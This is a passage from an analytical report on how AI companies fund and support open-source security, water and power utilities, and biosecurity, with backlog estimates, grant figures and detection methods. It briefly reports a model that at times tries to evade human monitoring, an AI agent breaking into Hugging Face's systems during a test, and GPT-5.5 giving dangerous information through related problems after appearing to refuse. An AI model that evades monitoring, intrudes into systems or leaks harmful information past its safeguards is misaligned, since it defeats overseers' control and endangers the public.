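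Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck used the wrong number in its headline, but it was right that fixes lag far behind discoveries.

### How fast the backlog grows

The dashboard totals for May and November make it possible to estimate the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average per week |
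|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | +638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

If r is the number of new reports a week, f the number of fixes a week and B₀ the backlog at the start, the backlog after t weeks is:

B(t) = B₀ + (r − f) × t

With 149 reports and 23 fixes a week, the backlog grows by 126 flaws a week. It tripled in less than six months, and at the same rates it would reach about 8,000 by May 2027. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would still need almost four years to clear the November backlog at their current pace. To stop the backlog from growing, maintainers would have to fix flaws about six and a half times as fast, or Anthropic would have to report far fewer.

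These are rough estimates. Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total, and the May total may still contain some, so the true number of new reports could be higher. But maintainers will decide that some of the reported flaws need no fix, and others may already have been fixed without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic has a second backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. Up to about 4,150 confirmed flaws were still waiting, though some are duplicates. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. About 28,000 more candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported. Holding reports back spares maintainers extra work, but it leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw. Sometimes another researcher or the maintainers find the flaw first and fix it. Garrity identified 18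 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

### What the reports do to maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month but was receiving about 70 by August. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

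Maintainers used to complain about the quality of the reports they received. In January 2026 Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty because so many AI-written reports were worthless. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect of OpenSSF, says this changed in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their programs for defenders. Since then, maintainers have mostly received reports of real problems, which they cannot throw away. Stenberg explains that if curl refuses a CVE for a genuine flaw, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue it.

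The companies' programs are only part of the cause, since anyone can search open-source code with a public model. Stenberg thought other people would probably have reported the same findings separately if curl had not asked Anthropic for them.

On 26 October curl stopped handling most vulnerabilities in private. People who find a flaw of low or medium severity must now post it on curl's public issue tracker. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers were overloaded and that the project was trying "to not drown". He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before release. Until now, researchers have fed each published fix into their AI models to look for mistakes in it, producing another round of reports.

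This change gives up some of the protection of coordinated disclosure. Attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is ready, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to use it. He considers the risk tolerable because the most serious flaws stay private. The curl project accepts it for lesser flaws in return for help with the number of reports it receives.

### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

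Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months but had been able to review only about 6,000. In response to this backlog, it announced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Projects that join get free, repeated scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and their maintainers receive the reports as soon as each scan ends, without waiting for a human check.

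Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. An unchecked report does not start the usual 90-day countdown to publication. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible but excludes the overloaded projects whose flaws may have been waiting longest.

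In an early trial, professional security testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects that the scanner had rated serious. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including the unedited ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report that comes with a working attack saves an engineer much of the triage, because the engineer can run the attack and see the damage.

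curl's experience was worse. The project joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in its code, as Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week November 14, 2026*, explains. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 reported vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck and the press soon reported that curl had rejected 19 of the first 34 vulnerability reports, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine.

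The final count was lower still. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict on all 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the accuracy rate Anthropic gives for its findings in general. But only 11% described a vulnerability, a share below curl's average for 2026, although the project had also become stricter about what it counts as one. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality, but that far too many of them presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

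The trial and curl's result are compatible because the trial covered findings that the scanner rated serious, while in curl's batch the scanner had rated 44 findings low and one medium. Security researchers had already searched curl's code more thoroughly than almost any other, so a less examined project would probably get more serious findings from its first scan.

Even the rejected reports created work. Stenberg entered all 45 into curl's tracker over several days. The maintainers then had to read each one, which took longer because AI reports are wordy. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often somebody had to write a new one. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs remained unfixed, and no user had complained of problems like these. Stenberg wrote that curl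 might leave the program if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Cash and credits

AI companies have also given money. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI. AWS gave $2.5 million. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a related project that gives grants for open-source security, manage the money. They plan to spend it on tools, automation and training that help maintainers keep up with AI-generated reports.

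Anthropic has also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. That sum may include its share of the $12.5 million, so the two announcements total at most $16.5 million in cash.

Anthropic's largest contribution to open-source security is its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which consists entirely of credits for using Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the fund in August. The credits will go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and name the recipients later, so the $35 million was a pledge at that point.

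Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch or sort out duplicates, which would save maintainers some time, but they cannot pay a person to decide whether the patch is right. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) observes that credits help projects that already have people to use them. Cash can hire those people, but there is little of it. If Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF divided the $12.5 million equally among the 680 projects that have received flaw reports from Anthropic, each would get about $18,000, enough for perhaps a month or two of an experienced engineer's time.

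Other organisations have started larger efforts. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are putting $5 billion into Lightwell, which repairs open-source software for Red Hat's business customers. In June the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a project to coordinate repairs. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to collect vulnerability reports and speed up fixes in open-source software and critical infrastructure. These efforts may eventually matter more than the AI companies' grants, but most were only a few months old when curl changed its policy.

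### Whether money leads to fixes

The evidence that funding improves open-source security is encouraging but indirect. AWS says four years of Alpha-Omega grants have improved security, but AWS is one of the donors.

curl's work with the security company Aisle is a better example. Aisle's engineers used AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 vulnerabilities that received CVEs, more than any other group or person has found in the project. In Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, the maintainer who complained about Anthropic's 45 reports has only praise for these. He credits the skilled people behind the findings. They checked them carefully, and Aisle's staff also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Aisle sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but Stenberg had no evident reason to flatter it.

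OpenAI's Patch the Planet also pays engineers to check findings and write patches. About 23% of its issues have an accepted fix, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. KIberblick, whose small service checks each flaw before reporting it, says that projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the programs chose different projects and counted different kinds of problem, but they fit the view that a finder who pays for more of the work gets more fixes.

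Paid staff also seem to explain why companies repair flaws quickly. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported in its first months of scanning. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

None of these cases compares similar projects with and without funding. Money also cannot quickly replace people who know the code. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time and may have to drop curl's support for the library.

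### Installing fixes in a hurry

Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not have reached many users. Companies also struggle to fix flaws in the software they run. Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

Anthropic has advised organisations to spend less time testing patches so that they can install them sooner. This gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but a poorly tested update can break a system.

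## Subsidised AI access for water, power and local government

Water and power plants run on operational technology, the controllers, control software and industrial networks that open valves and switch current. A water supply has to keep running, and a faulty update can stop the pumps. The equipment stays in service for decades, and operators often cannot take it offline to install a fix, so known flaws can stay open for years, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. Dragos' *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) adds that many devices communicate in their makers' own protocols, which ordinary security tools handle badly. Dragos sells specialised tools for these systems, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

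Small operators also lack people and money. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural water systems face severe funding shortages and usually have no security expert. In *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026), the head of the water sector's information-sharing body says the sector's main weaknesses include vulnerable controllers, equipment that anyone can reach over the internet, insecure connections through outside contractors, and poor basic security at smaller utilities. A good technician could find most of these problems without a frontier model, but many utilities have no such technician.

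In July 2026 suspected Iran-linked attackers hit drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 US states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In many cases they locked operators out of their own networks, and several temporary water shutoffs followed.

### The open letter of 27 August

The next month, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed an open letter on cyber defence. They warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and that defenders had limited time to prepare. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives the full text.

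The signatories wanted AI developers to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially to essential services with small security budgets. They also wanted developers to report flaws privately, make sure fixes work, and share their tools and threat assessments. They called on governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI. Governments would also coordinate the response to attacks and impose consequences on the attackers.

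The letter contains no sums or deadlines, so nobody can later show that a signatory fell short. Its requests to developers do not include a binding duty to test models or limit their release. The signatories did not argue against such duties either, so a supporter of rules on developers could have signed it.

Many of the signatories sell the security products and services they want governments to fund. One published list of signatories includes banks, software makers and security companies but no water or power utilities. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* that EU law already requires the reporting that the companies were requesting.

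### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published a week later on 3 September, pledges $1 billion to help essential services use its Daybreak security tools. The money covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to models and products, but OpenAI did not say how much would go to each. In one passage it describes the whole $1 billion as subsidised access. The split matters because a utility with no security staff may need a week of an engineer's time far more than additional use of a model.

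The program starts in the United States and gives priority to water, wastewater and electricity operators. State and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with limited security resources can also apply. Later in September OpenAI agreed to extend Daybreak to Ukraine, where the government plans to automate some of the defence of its critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*). The $1 billion is a global commitment, although some coverage of the partnership implied it was for Ukraine alone.

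OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. They would have to use an average of about $38 million a week, and they are largely organisations with few people to use it. By comparison, after the July attacks OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, Daybreak access and technical help.

Governments still have to pay for some subsidised access. The week after the pledge, OpenAI said that every verified government body could have Daybreak Blue, the level for common defensive work, at half the commercial price. Governments would pay full price for Daybreak Red, which includes specialised models for more sensitive work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. It is unclear whether the discounts count towards the $1 billion.

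OpenAI also had its own reasons to make a large gesture. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that the company released its new model Astra on the same day and said that Astra could at times try to evade human monitoring. In July, during a test, an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that offers help to repair its reputation may stop helping once the scrutiny ends.

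Half of the six months had passed by early December, but it is unclear how much of the $1 billion recipients had used by then or how many of them were small utilities. OpenAI's launch figures were for Daybreak as a whole, which had thousands of users at 2,000 approved organisations, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI had also held two meetings for utilities. The utilities at the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half of the US population. Large utilities probably account for most of that figure, and attending a meeting does not in itself make a water supply safer.

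The best evidence of actual protection comes from the smaller offer that followed the July attacks. OpenAI reported that teams at some utilities used its help to review code and system settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, without interrupting the water supply. It did not name the utilities or say how many there were.

### The pilot with state and local defenders

Part of the program goes through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local bodies about threats and helps them respond to attacks. Thousands of public organisations use it, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces. Its parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (2026), announced a pilot with OpenAI on the day of the pledge. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months, the same period OpenAI has set for using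 the $1 billion.

The organisers plan to recruit organisations of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience. Participants will get training and hands-on help in using OpenAI's models to find weaknesses, check them and decide which to fix first. The Center for Internet Security will then publish guidance and recommendations for other organisations. It did not announce a budget or the number of participants.

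The pilot will protect its participants directly, but most MS-ISAC members can benefit only later, if the guidance is good and somebody pays to implement it. The Center for Internet Security signed the August letter and is running the pilot with the company whose product it is evaluating.

### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer

Anthropic had made a smaller offer earlier, in June 2026, of up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, so the fund would cover 150 of them at the maximum. They also got weekly training and help from Anthropic's technical staff. The credits covered Anthropic's publicly available models but not Mythos, the restricted model in Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that one state's security team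 had found more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours, but StateScoop did not report how many the team fixed.

Reports differ on whether states have received this help or only been offered it. Constantin wrote in October that Anthropic said it had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, wrote that Anthropic had offered that many states the help, which could include states that never accepted.

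On 8 October Anthropic took a different approach with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to 11 firms that already work for power, water and transport operators. Four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five specialise in security (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks), and two make industrial equipment (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation).

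Working through these firms makes sense because a utility's staff do not have to learn to use an AI model if the company that maintains their equipment can use one for them. A manufacturer can also repair its own controller software and send the fix to every customer, which no utility could do. These firms had already wanted a larger role. In May, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that they were annoyed at being left out when Anthropic first released Mythos to selected defenders.

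Anthropic did not say whether the 11 firms would get free use of its models or who would pay for the computing. If the firms have to pay, they may pass the cost on to the utilities. Sabin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is also unclear how the firms will test fixes without disrupting a utility's service. Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that critical infrastructure was "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". It is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods work.

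Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) described Project Watershed 250, a six-month government pilot that began in Texas on 31 August. Through it, Google, Microsoft and 11 other companies provide free security and AI services to water utilities that are short of resources. The state agency Texas Cyber Command oversees the work, with the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA as partners. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* (2026) refers to the water systems that 31 million Texans depend on, but that is the number of people who could eventually benefit, not the number the pilot has protected so far.

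### One small water utility

A hypothetical water utility supplies 3,000 homes and has the weaknesses common in the sector. Four employees run the pumps and repair the pipes, and none knows much about computer security. A 20-year-old controller starts and stops the pumps. The contractor who installed it still maintains it over the internet, using a password that several people share.

The utility gets free access to a frontier model. An employee pastes in the settings of the firewall, which filters internet traffic, and asks the model to look for mistakes. The model finds that anybody on the internet can reach the controller. The employee closes that opening and gives each of the contractor's staff a separate login that requires a second proof of identity. These changes remove an attacker's two easiest ways in without stopping any pumps. The model can also help write a plan for running the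 pumps by hand during an attack.

The employee still needed enough skill to know which settings to copy and to judge whether the advice was safe. A wrong change could lock out the contractor during an emergency. An hour with an engineer would reduce that risk, so the training and support in these programs may be worth more to the utility than the credits.

The controller is a harder problem. Suppose it has a known flaw and its maker stopped issuing updates ten years ago. The model can explain how an attacker might use the flaw, but the utility has no source code to repair and no fix to install. It needs a new controller, an engineer to program it, and a planned period when staff work the pumps by hand, and even $100,000 in model credits would not pay for any of these.

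Until the utility can afford a replacement, it can put the old controller on a separate network that few people can reach. The August letter recommends this kind of protection for systems that nobody can patch. The model can draft the network design, but somebody still has to buy the equipment, install it and check that the pumps respond.

If the flaw is in a controller that the maker still supports, Anthropic's approach could help more than giving the utility its own account, because the maker could use the model to write and test a fix. The utility would still have to choose a time when demand is low, stop a pump and install the fix.

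If an attacker gets into a town's water control system at three in the morning, software that uses the model could detect the unusual activity and raise an alarm. The alarm protects the town only if somebody answers it and knows how to switch the pumps to manual control.

### Public money and volunteers

Company help is arriving as federal support shrinks. StateScoop reported in June that state and local governments were struggling to fill gaps left after the Trump administration cancelled federal funding and programs, including the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and MS-ISAC. OpenAI is supporting a pilot at an organisation that has lost federal support. A town that loses a grant that would have paid for a technician and gains free use of a model may be worse protected than before.

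Project Watershed 250 shows that the federal government has not withdrawn altogether. The government had been preparing the pilot for months before the July attacks, and the national cyber director said that lessons from Texas would inform any expansion to other states. But the pilot relies on companies' services and does not replace national funding for staff and equipment.

The Water Watch Center, a volunteer effort, comes closer to what the invented utility needs at three in the morning. The National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched it in August, and it pays security firms to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise their staff. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states, according to Geller. The utilities pay nothing and do not need to operate an AI model.

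However, the center depends on donations. Geller (2026) reported in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that DEF CON Franklin was looking for philanthropic grants when the center opened, and that its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky also call for federal support in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), to pay for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones. A utility expects to use a controller for decades, and neither a donor's grant nor an AI company's six-month subsidy can guarantee the money to maintain it for that long.

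## Biosecurity investments, grants and credits

Biological defence, like replacing an old pump controller, requires physical work that a free AI model can't do. A model can suggest a vaccine, but a laboratory has to test it, a factory has to make it, and nurses have to give it to people. OpenAI's June 2026 biodefence plan names five areas of work but has no budget. Separately, the company and its nonprofit arm have provided support by investing in start-ups, making cash grants and offering free use of AI models.

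### The layers of biological defence

Suppose somebody tries to start a pandemic with an engineered virus. Society has four chances to stop the attack or limit the damage:

1. Controls on materials can keep the attacker from getting the DNA. Companies now make DNA to order cheaply and reliably, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) explains, and a supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one.
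2. Early detection can reveal the outbreak while few people have caught the virus.
3. Protective equipment and clean air can slow the spread. A tight-fitting respirator filters out an airborne virus even if nobody has identified it yet.
4. Vaccines and treatments can protect people for longer, but researchers usually have to know the pathogen before they can design them.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no single measure is enough and that defences have to cover many steps on the way to a weapon. It identifies oversight of DNA synthesis and safeguards on AI models as two critical points.

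Because AI could help people create many different pathogens, Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to favour defences that work regardless of the pathogen. Respirators, clean air and detection systems that don't need a list of known threats fit that description well. Most vaccines don't, since each protects against one disease or a few related ones.

### Shares in Valthos and Red Queen Bio

In October 2025 the New York start-up Valthos announced $30 million in funding from OpenAI and two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Lux Capital, according to *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025). Valthos had nine staff. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025) describes its product as an early-warning system that uses data from air, wastewater and government sources. Chief executive Kathleen McMahon said deterring an attack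 also requires updating countermeasures, so the company's work belongs mainly to the detection layer and partly to vaccines and treatments.

Red Queen Bio, which raised its $15 million the next month, works on vaccines and treatments. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal, describes the company as a spin-out from HelixNano. The founders plan to use AI models and automated laboratories to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare countermeasures in advance. TechInformed names three other investors in the round: Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures.

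The two rounds total $45 million, but OpenAI supplied only part of that. If the three named investors in Valthos had contributed equally, OpenAI's share of that $30 million round would have been $10 million. Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) identifies the investor as the OpenAI Startup Fund, and a venture fund can invest other people's money, so some of the share attributed to OpenAI may not have been its own money.

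Valthos works with governments and life-science organisations, and if they buy enough of its software, its shares will gain value. Taxpayers would then be paying for the defence, and the investors would keep part of the profit. If Valthos fails, as many young companies do, the investors will have paid for some defensive research and received nothing. Until the investors sell their shares, nobody can tell how much of the investment was a cost.

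OpenAI's investment probably made more of a difference at Red Queen Bio, where it led the round, than at Valthos. Two well-known venture firms also backed Valthos, which might have raised the money without OpenAI.

Both companies have ties that could affect their judgment. Valthos co-founder Tess van Stekelenburg came from Lux Capital, so Lux was backing a colleague's company. Red Queen Bio works with frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, which is now its lead investor. If its researchers found that an OpenAI model made an attack much easier, they would have to report a problem with their main backer's product. OpenAI can also profit from selling both capable models and protection against their misuse. None of this is evidence of bad conduct, and a start-up in this field has good reason to work closely with developers because it needs to understand their models.

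### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

A grant is a clearer contribution than an investment because the donor gets no shares. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share details soon. That is a small part of the $25 billion the Foundation has promised for resilience and curing disease. The grants cover all four areas of the resilience program, and the Foundation did not say how much would go to biology.

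The only large biosecurity award with a named recipient and a published amount is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on early pandemic detection. If that money comes from the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of the total. In November, none of the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page was a list of resilience grants; they covered subjects such as farming forecasts, city services and new board members.

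The Foundation has been more open about its medical research than about its biosecurity work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named and described some of the projects, including one that tests whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. Biosecurity may justify more secrecy, since a full account of a detection system could help someone evade it. But the name of a recipient and the size of the grant would rarely reveal much.

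### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI, not its Foundation, announced a much smaller set of grants on 17 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), 14 projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, gives the same collective total. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* instead reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, which would bring the total credits to as much as $14 million.

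Nine of the projects concern the economy and public services, and five concern resilience. Only one of these is clearly about biosecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, will study how experts in different countries can legally share information about the biological risks of AI. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American that confusion over differing national rules hinders this sharing, and that information has to move between laboratories as well as across borders. NTI will use its credits to help tag and analyse information.

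The project doesn't fit neatly into any of the four layers, but it could help all of them, for example if an AI developer discovered a new way to get around DNA screening and needed to warn suppliers abroad. The work will take six months and produce a legal study and a basic design, which OpenAI expects in 2027. Somebody else would have to build and run the system.

### How SecureBio looks for a new virus

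An ordinary laboratory test for a virus looks for a genetic sequence that scientists have chosen in advance. It works well for influenza, but it can miss an engineered virus that matches nothing on the list. SecureBio uses *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads the DNA and RNA in a sample without deciding beforehand what to look for. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff collect wastewater, which contains material from thousands of people, or swabs from volunteers' noses, and send the samples to a laboratory.
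2. The laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and prepares them for the sequencing machine. This step is called library preparation.
3. The machine reads millions or billions of short fragments on a disposable part called a flow cell. It reads each fragment from both ends, which produces a *read pair*.
4. Software compares the fragments with known genomes and flags suspicious ones. A fragment that joins part of a known virus to genes from something else, for instance, may be a sign of engineering.
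5. An AI system helps analyse the flags, and people decide whether to raise an alarm.

A new virus makes up only a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so the laboratory has to sequence a great deal of it to detect the virus. If one fragment in 100 million is viral, a sample of a billion read pairs would contain about ten from the virus, which might be enough to notice. A sample of 50 million would probably contain none.

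SecureBio expects the grant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It also plans to sequence an average of 80 billion read pairs a week and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities. It gave itself a year to meet these targets.

Most of the time saved will come from better organisation, not new science. SecureBio wants to move samples faster, automate library preparation, prepare many samples at once, and use large amounts of computing power in short bursts. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been handling far fewer because flow cells and other supplies cost too much. The grant's additionality is unusually easy to see because the laboratory already had the equipment and staff and lacked only money.

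### What eleven days are worth

The value of a faster result depends on how quickly the disease spreads. If the number of infected people doubles every d days, then over the eleven days saved it grows by a factor of

2^(11/d)

If infections double every four days, the factor is about 6.7, so an outbreak of 1,000 people on the day of the earlier warning would grow to about 6,700 by the day of the later one. If they double every week, the factor is about three.

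Reading more fragments also saves time, because the laboratory can detect a virus while fewer people carry it. In the simplest case, four times as much sequencing reveals a virus when a quarter as many people have it. That is two doublings earlier, or eight days if infections double every four days. The extra supplies could therefore matter nearly as much as the faster processing.

The earlier warning gives health officials more time to develop a specific test, isolate patients, tell hospital staff to wear respirators and begin work on a vaccine. It saves lives only if they use that time, and SecureBio itself says detection is worthwhile only when it is fast enough to trigger an effective response. Officials may hesitate to close schools over a few unfamiliar genetic fragments from a sewage plant, especially if earlier alarms were false.

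The system can't detect an outbreak in a city where nobody collects samples. A toxin, or a disease such as anthrax that doesn't normally spread from person to person, could kill many people before sewage samples gave a useful signal. The method may also miss some kinds of virus, so part of the grant pays to test its sensitivity and to have outside specialists try to evade it. SecureBio says robust protection for a whole country would need significantly more money, and it hopes to show governments and donors what such a system could do and what it would cost.

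### Taking OpenAI money while testing OpenAI models

Another SecureBio team tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help people cause biological harm, sometimes before the models are released. The grant therefore created a risk that the evaluators would soften their criticism to protect their colleagues' funding.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detection at SecureBio, had known about this problem from the start. In May 2025 he met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI and wanted to prepare for models that could help attackers cause a pandemic. When Kaufman told his team about the conversation, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making such models. Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways, but he expected other companies to keep advancing if OpenAI stopped, and he thought the world needed better detection regardless. Shavit and Zaremba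 later moved from the company to the Foundation, and the talks continued there.

The two sides agreed on several protections. The grant can pay only for detection, and it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say. The evaluation team has its own leadership, budget and deliverables, as well as a public policy on conflicts of interest. Kaufman says that Shavit also insisted on the separation and wanted to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

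In April 2026, the evaluators were assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the Foundation was still considering the grant, after months of encouraging talks. The evaluators' leaders knew about the application. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then solved a closely related problem, which gave the user much of the same information. The evaluators published this finding before the Foundation had decided. This is good evidence that the team was willing to criticise OpenAI with a grant at stake, though a single report cannot show how it will behave over years of funding.

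The formal separation also has limits. The Foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board members. A critical report that lowered OpenAI's value would also lower the value of the endowment, and SecureBio's staff would understand this without being threatened. Kaufman thinks a gradual drift towards generous evaluations is more likely than open pressure. He has promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses the detection money to influence the evaluations. He also worries that such grants could weaken developers' own safeguards or give OpenAI political cover.

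The evaluators already had a closer financial tie to OpenAI than the grant, because the company paid for their GPT-5.5 assessment. Developers commonly pay for such tests, and no internal barrier separates the evaluators from that money. Having a government agency or an independent fund pay them instead would remove more of the conflict of interest than any rule about the detection grant.

### Free use of GPT-Rosalind

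OpenAI's main credit program for biology, Rosalind Biodefense, launched in May 2026 and gives organisations that OpenAI trusts free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and other qualified teams. Applicants must explain how they will prevent misuse and share their results, and OpenAI favours projects that others will be able to use. OpenAI has not put a monetary value on the program.

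The first partners work in different layers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes four of them:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software to screen DNA orders. It tries to predict what a sequence would do, so it may catch a dangerous design that resembles no known pathogen.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with simulations and experiments to find possible countermeasures.
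- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging threats.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, is working towards developing a new vaccine within 100 days of a threat emerging.

As with Mythos, access to a restricted model may matter more to these partners than the discount. They still have to turn the model's suggestions into something that works. When OpenAI announced the program, Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model and Livermore was examining how it could help. The partners were just starting their work, and OpenAI had no protective results to report.

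### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a much larger project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will use AI for two initial tasks, detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. It presents the lab as having up to £300 million behind it:

| Source | Contribution |
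|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support |
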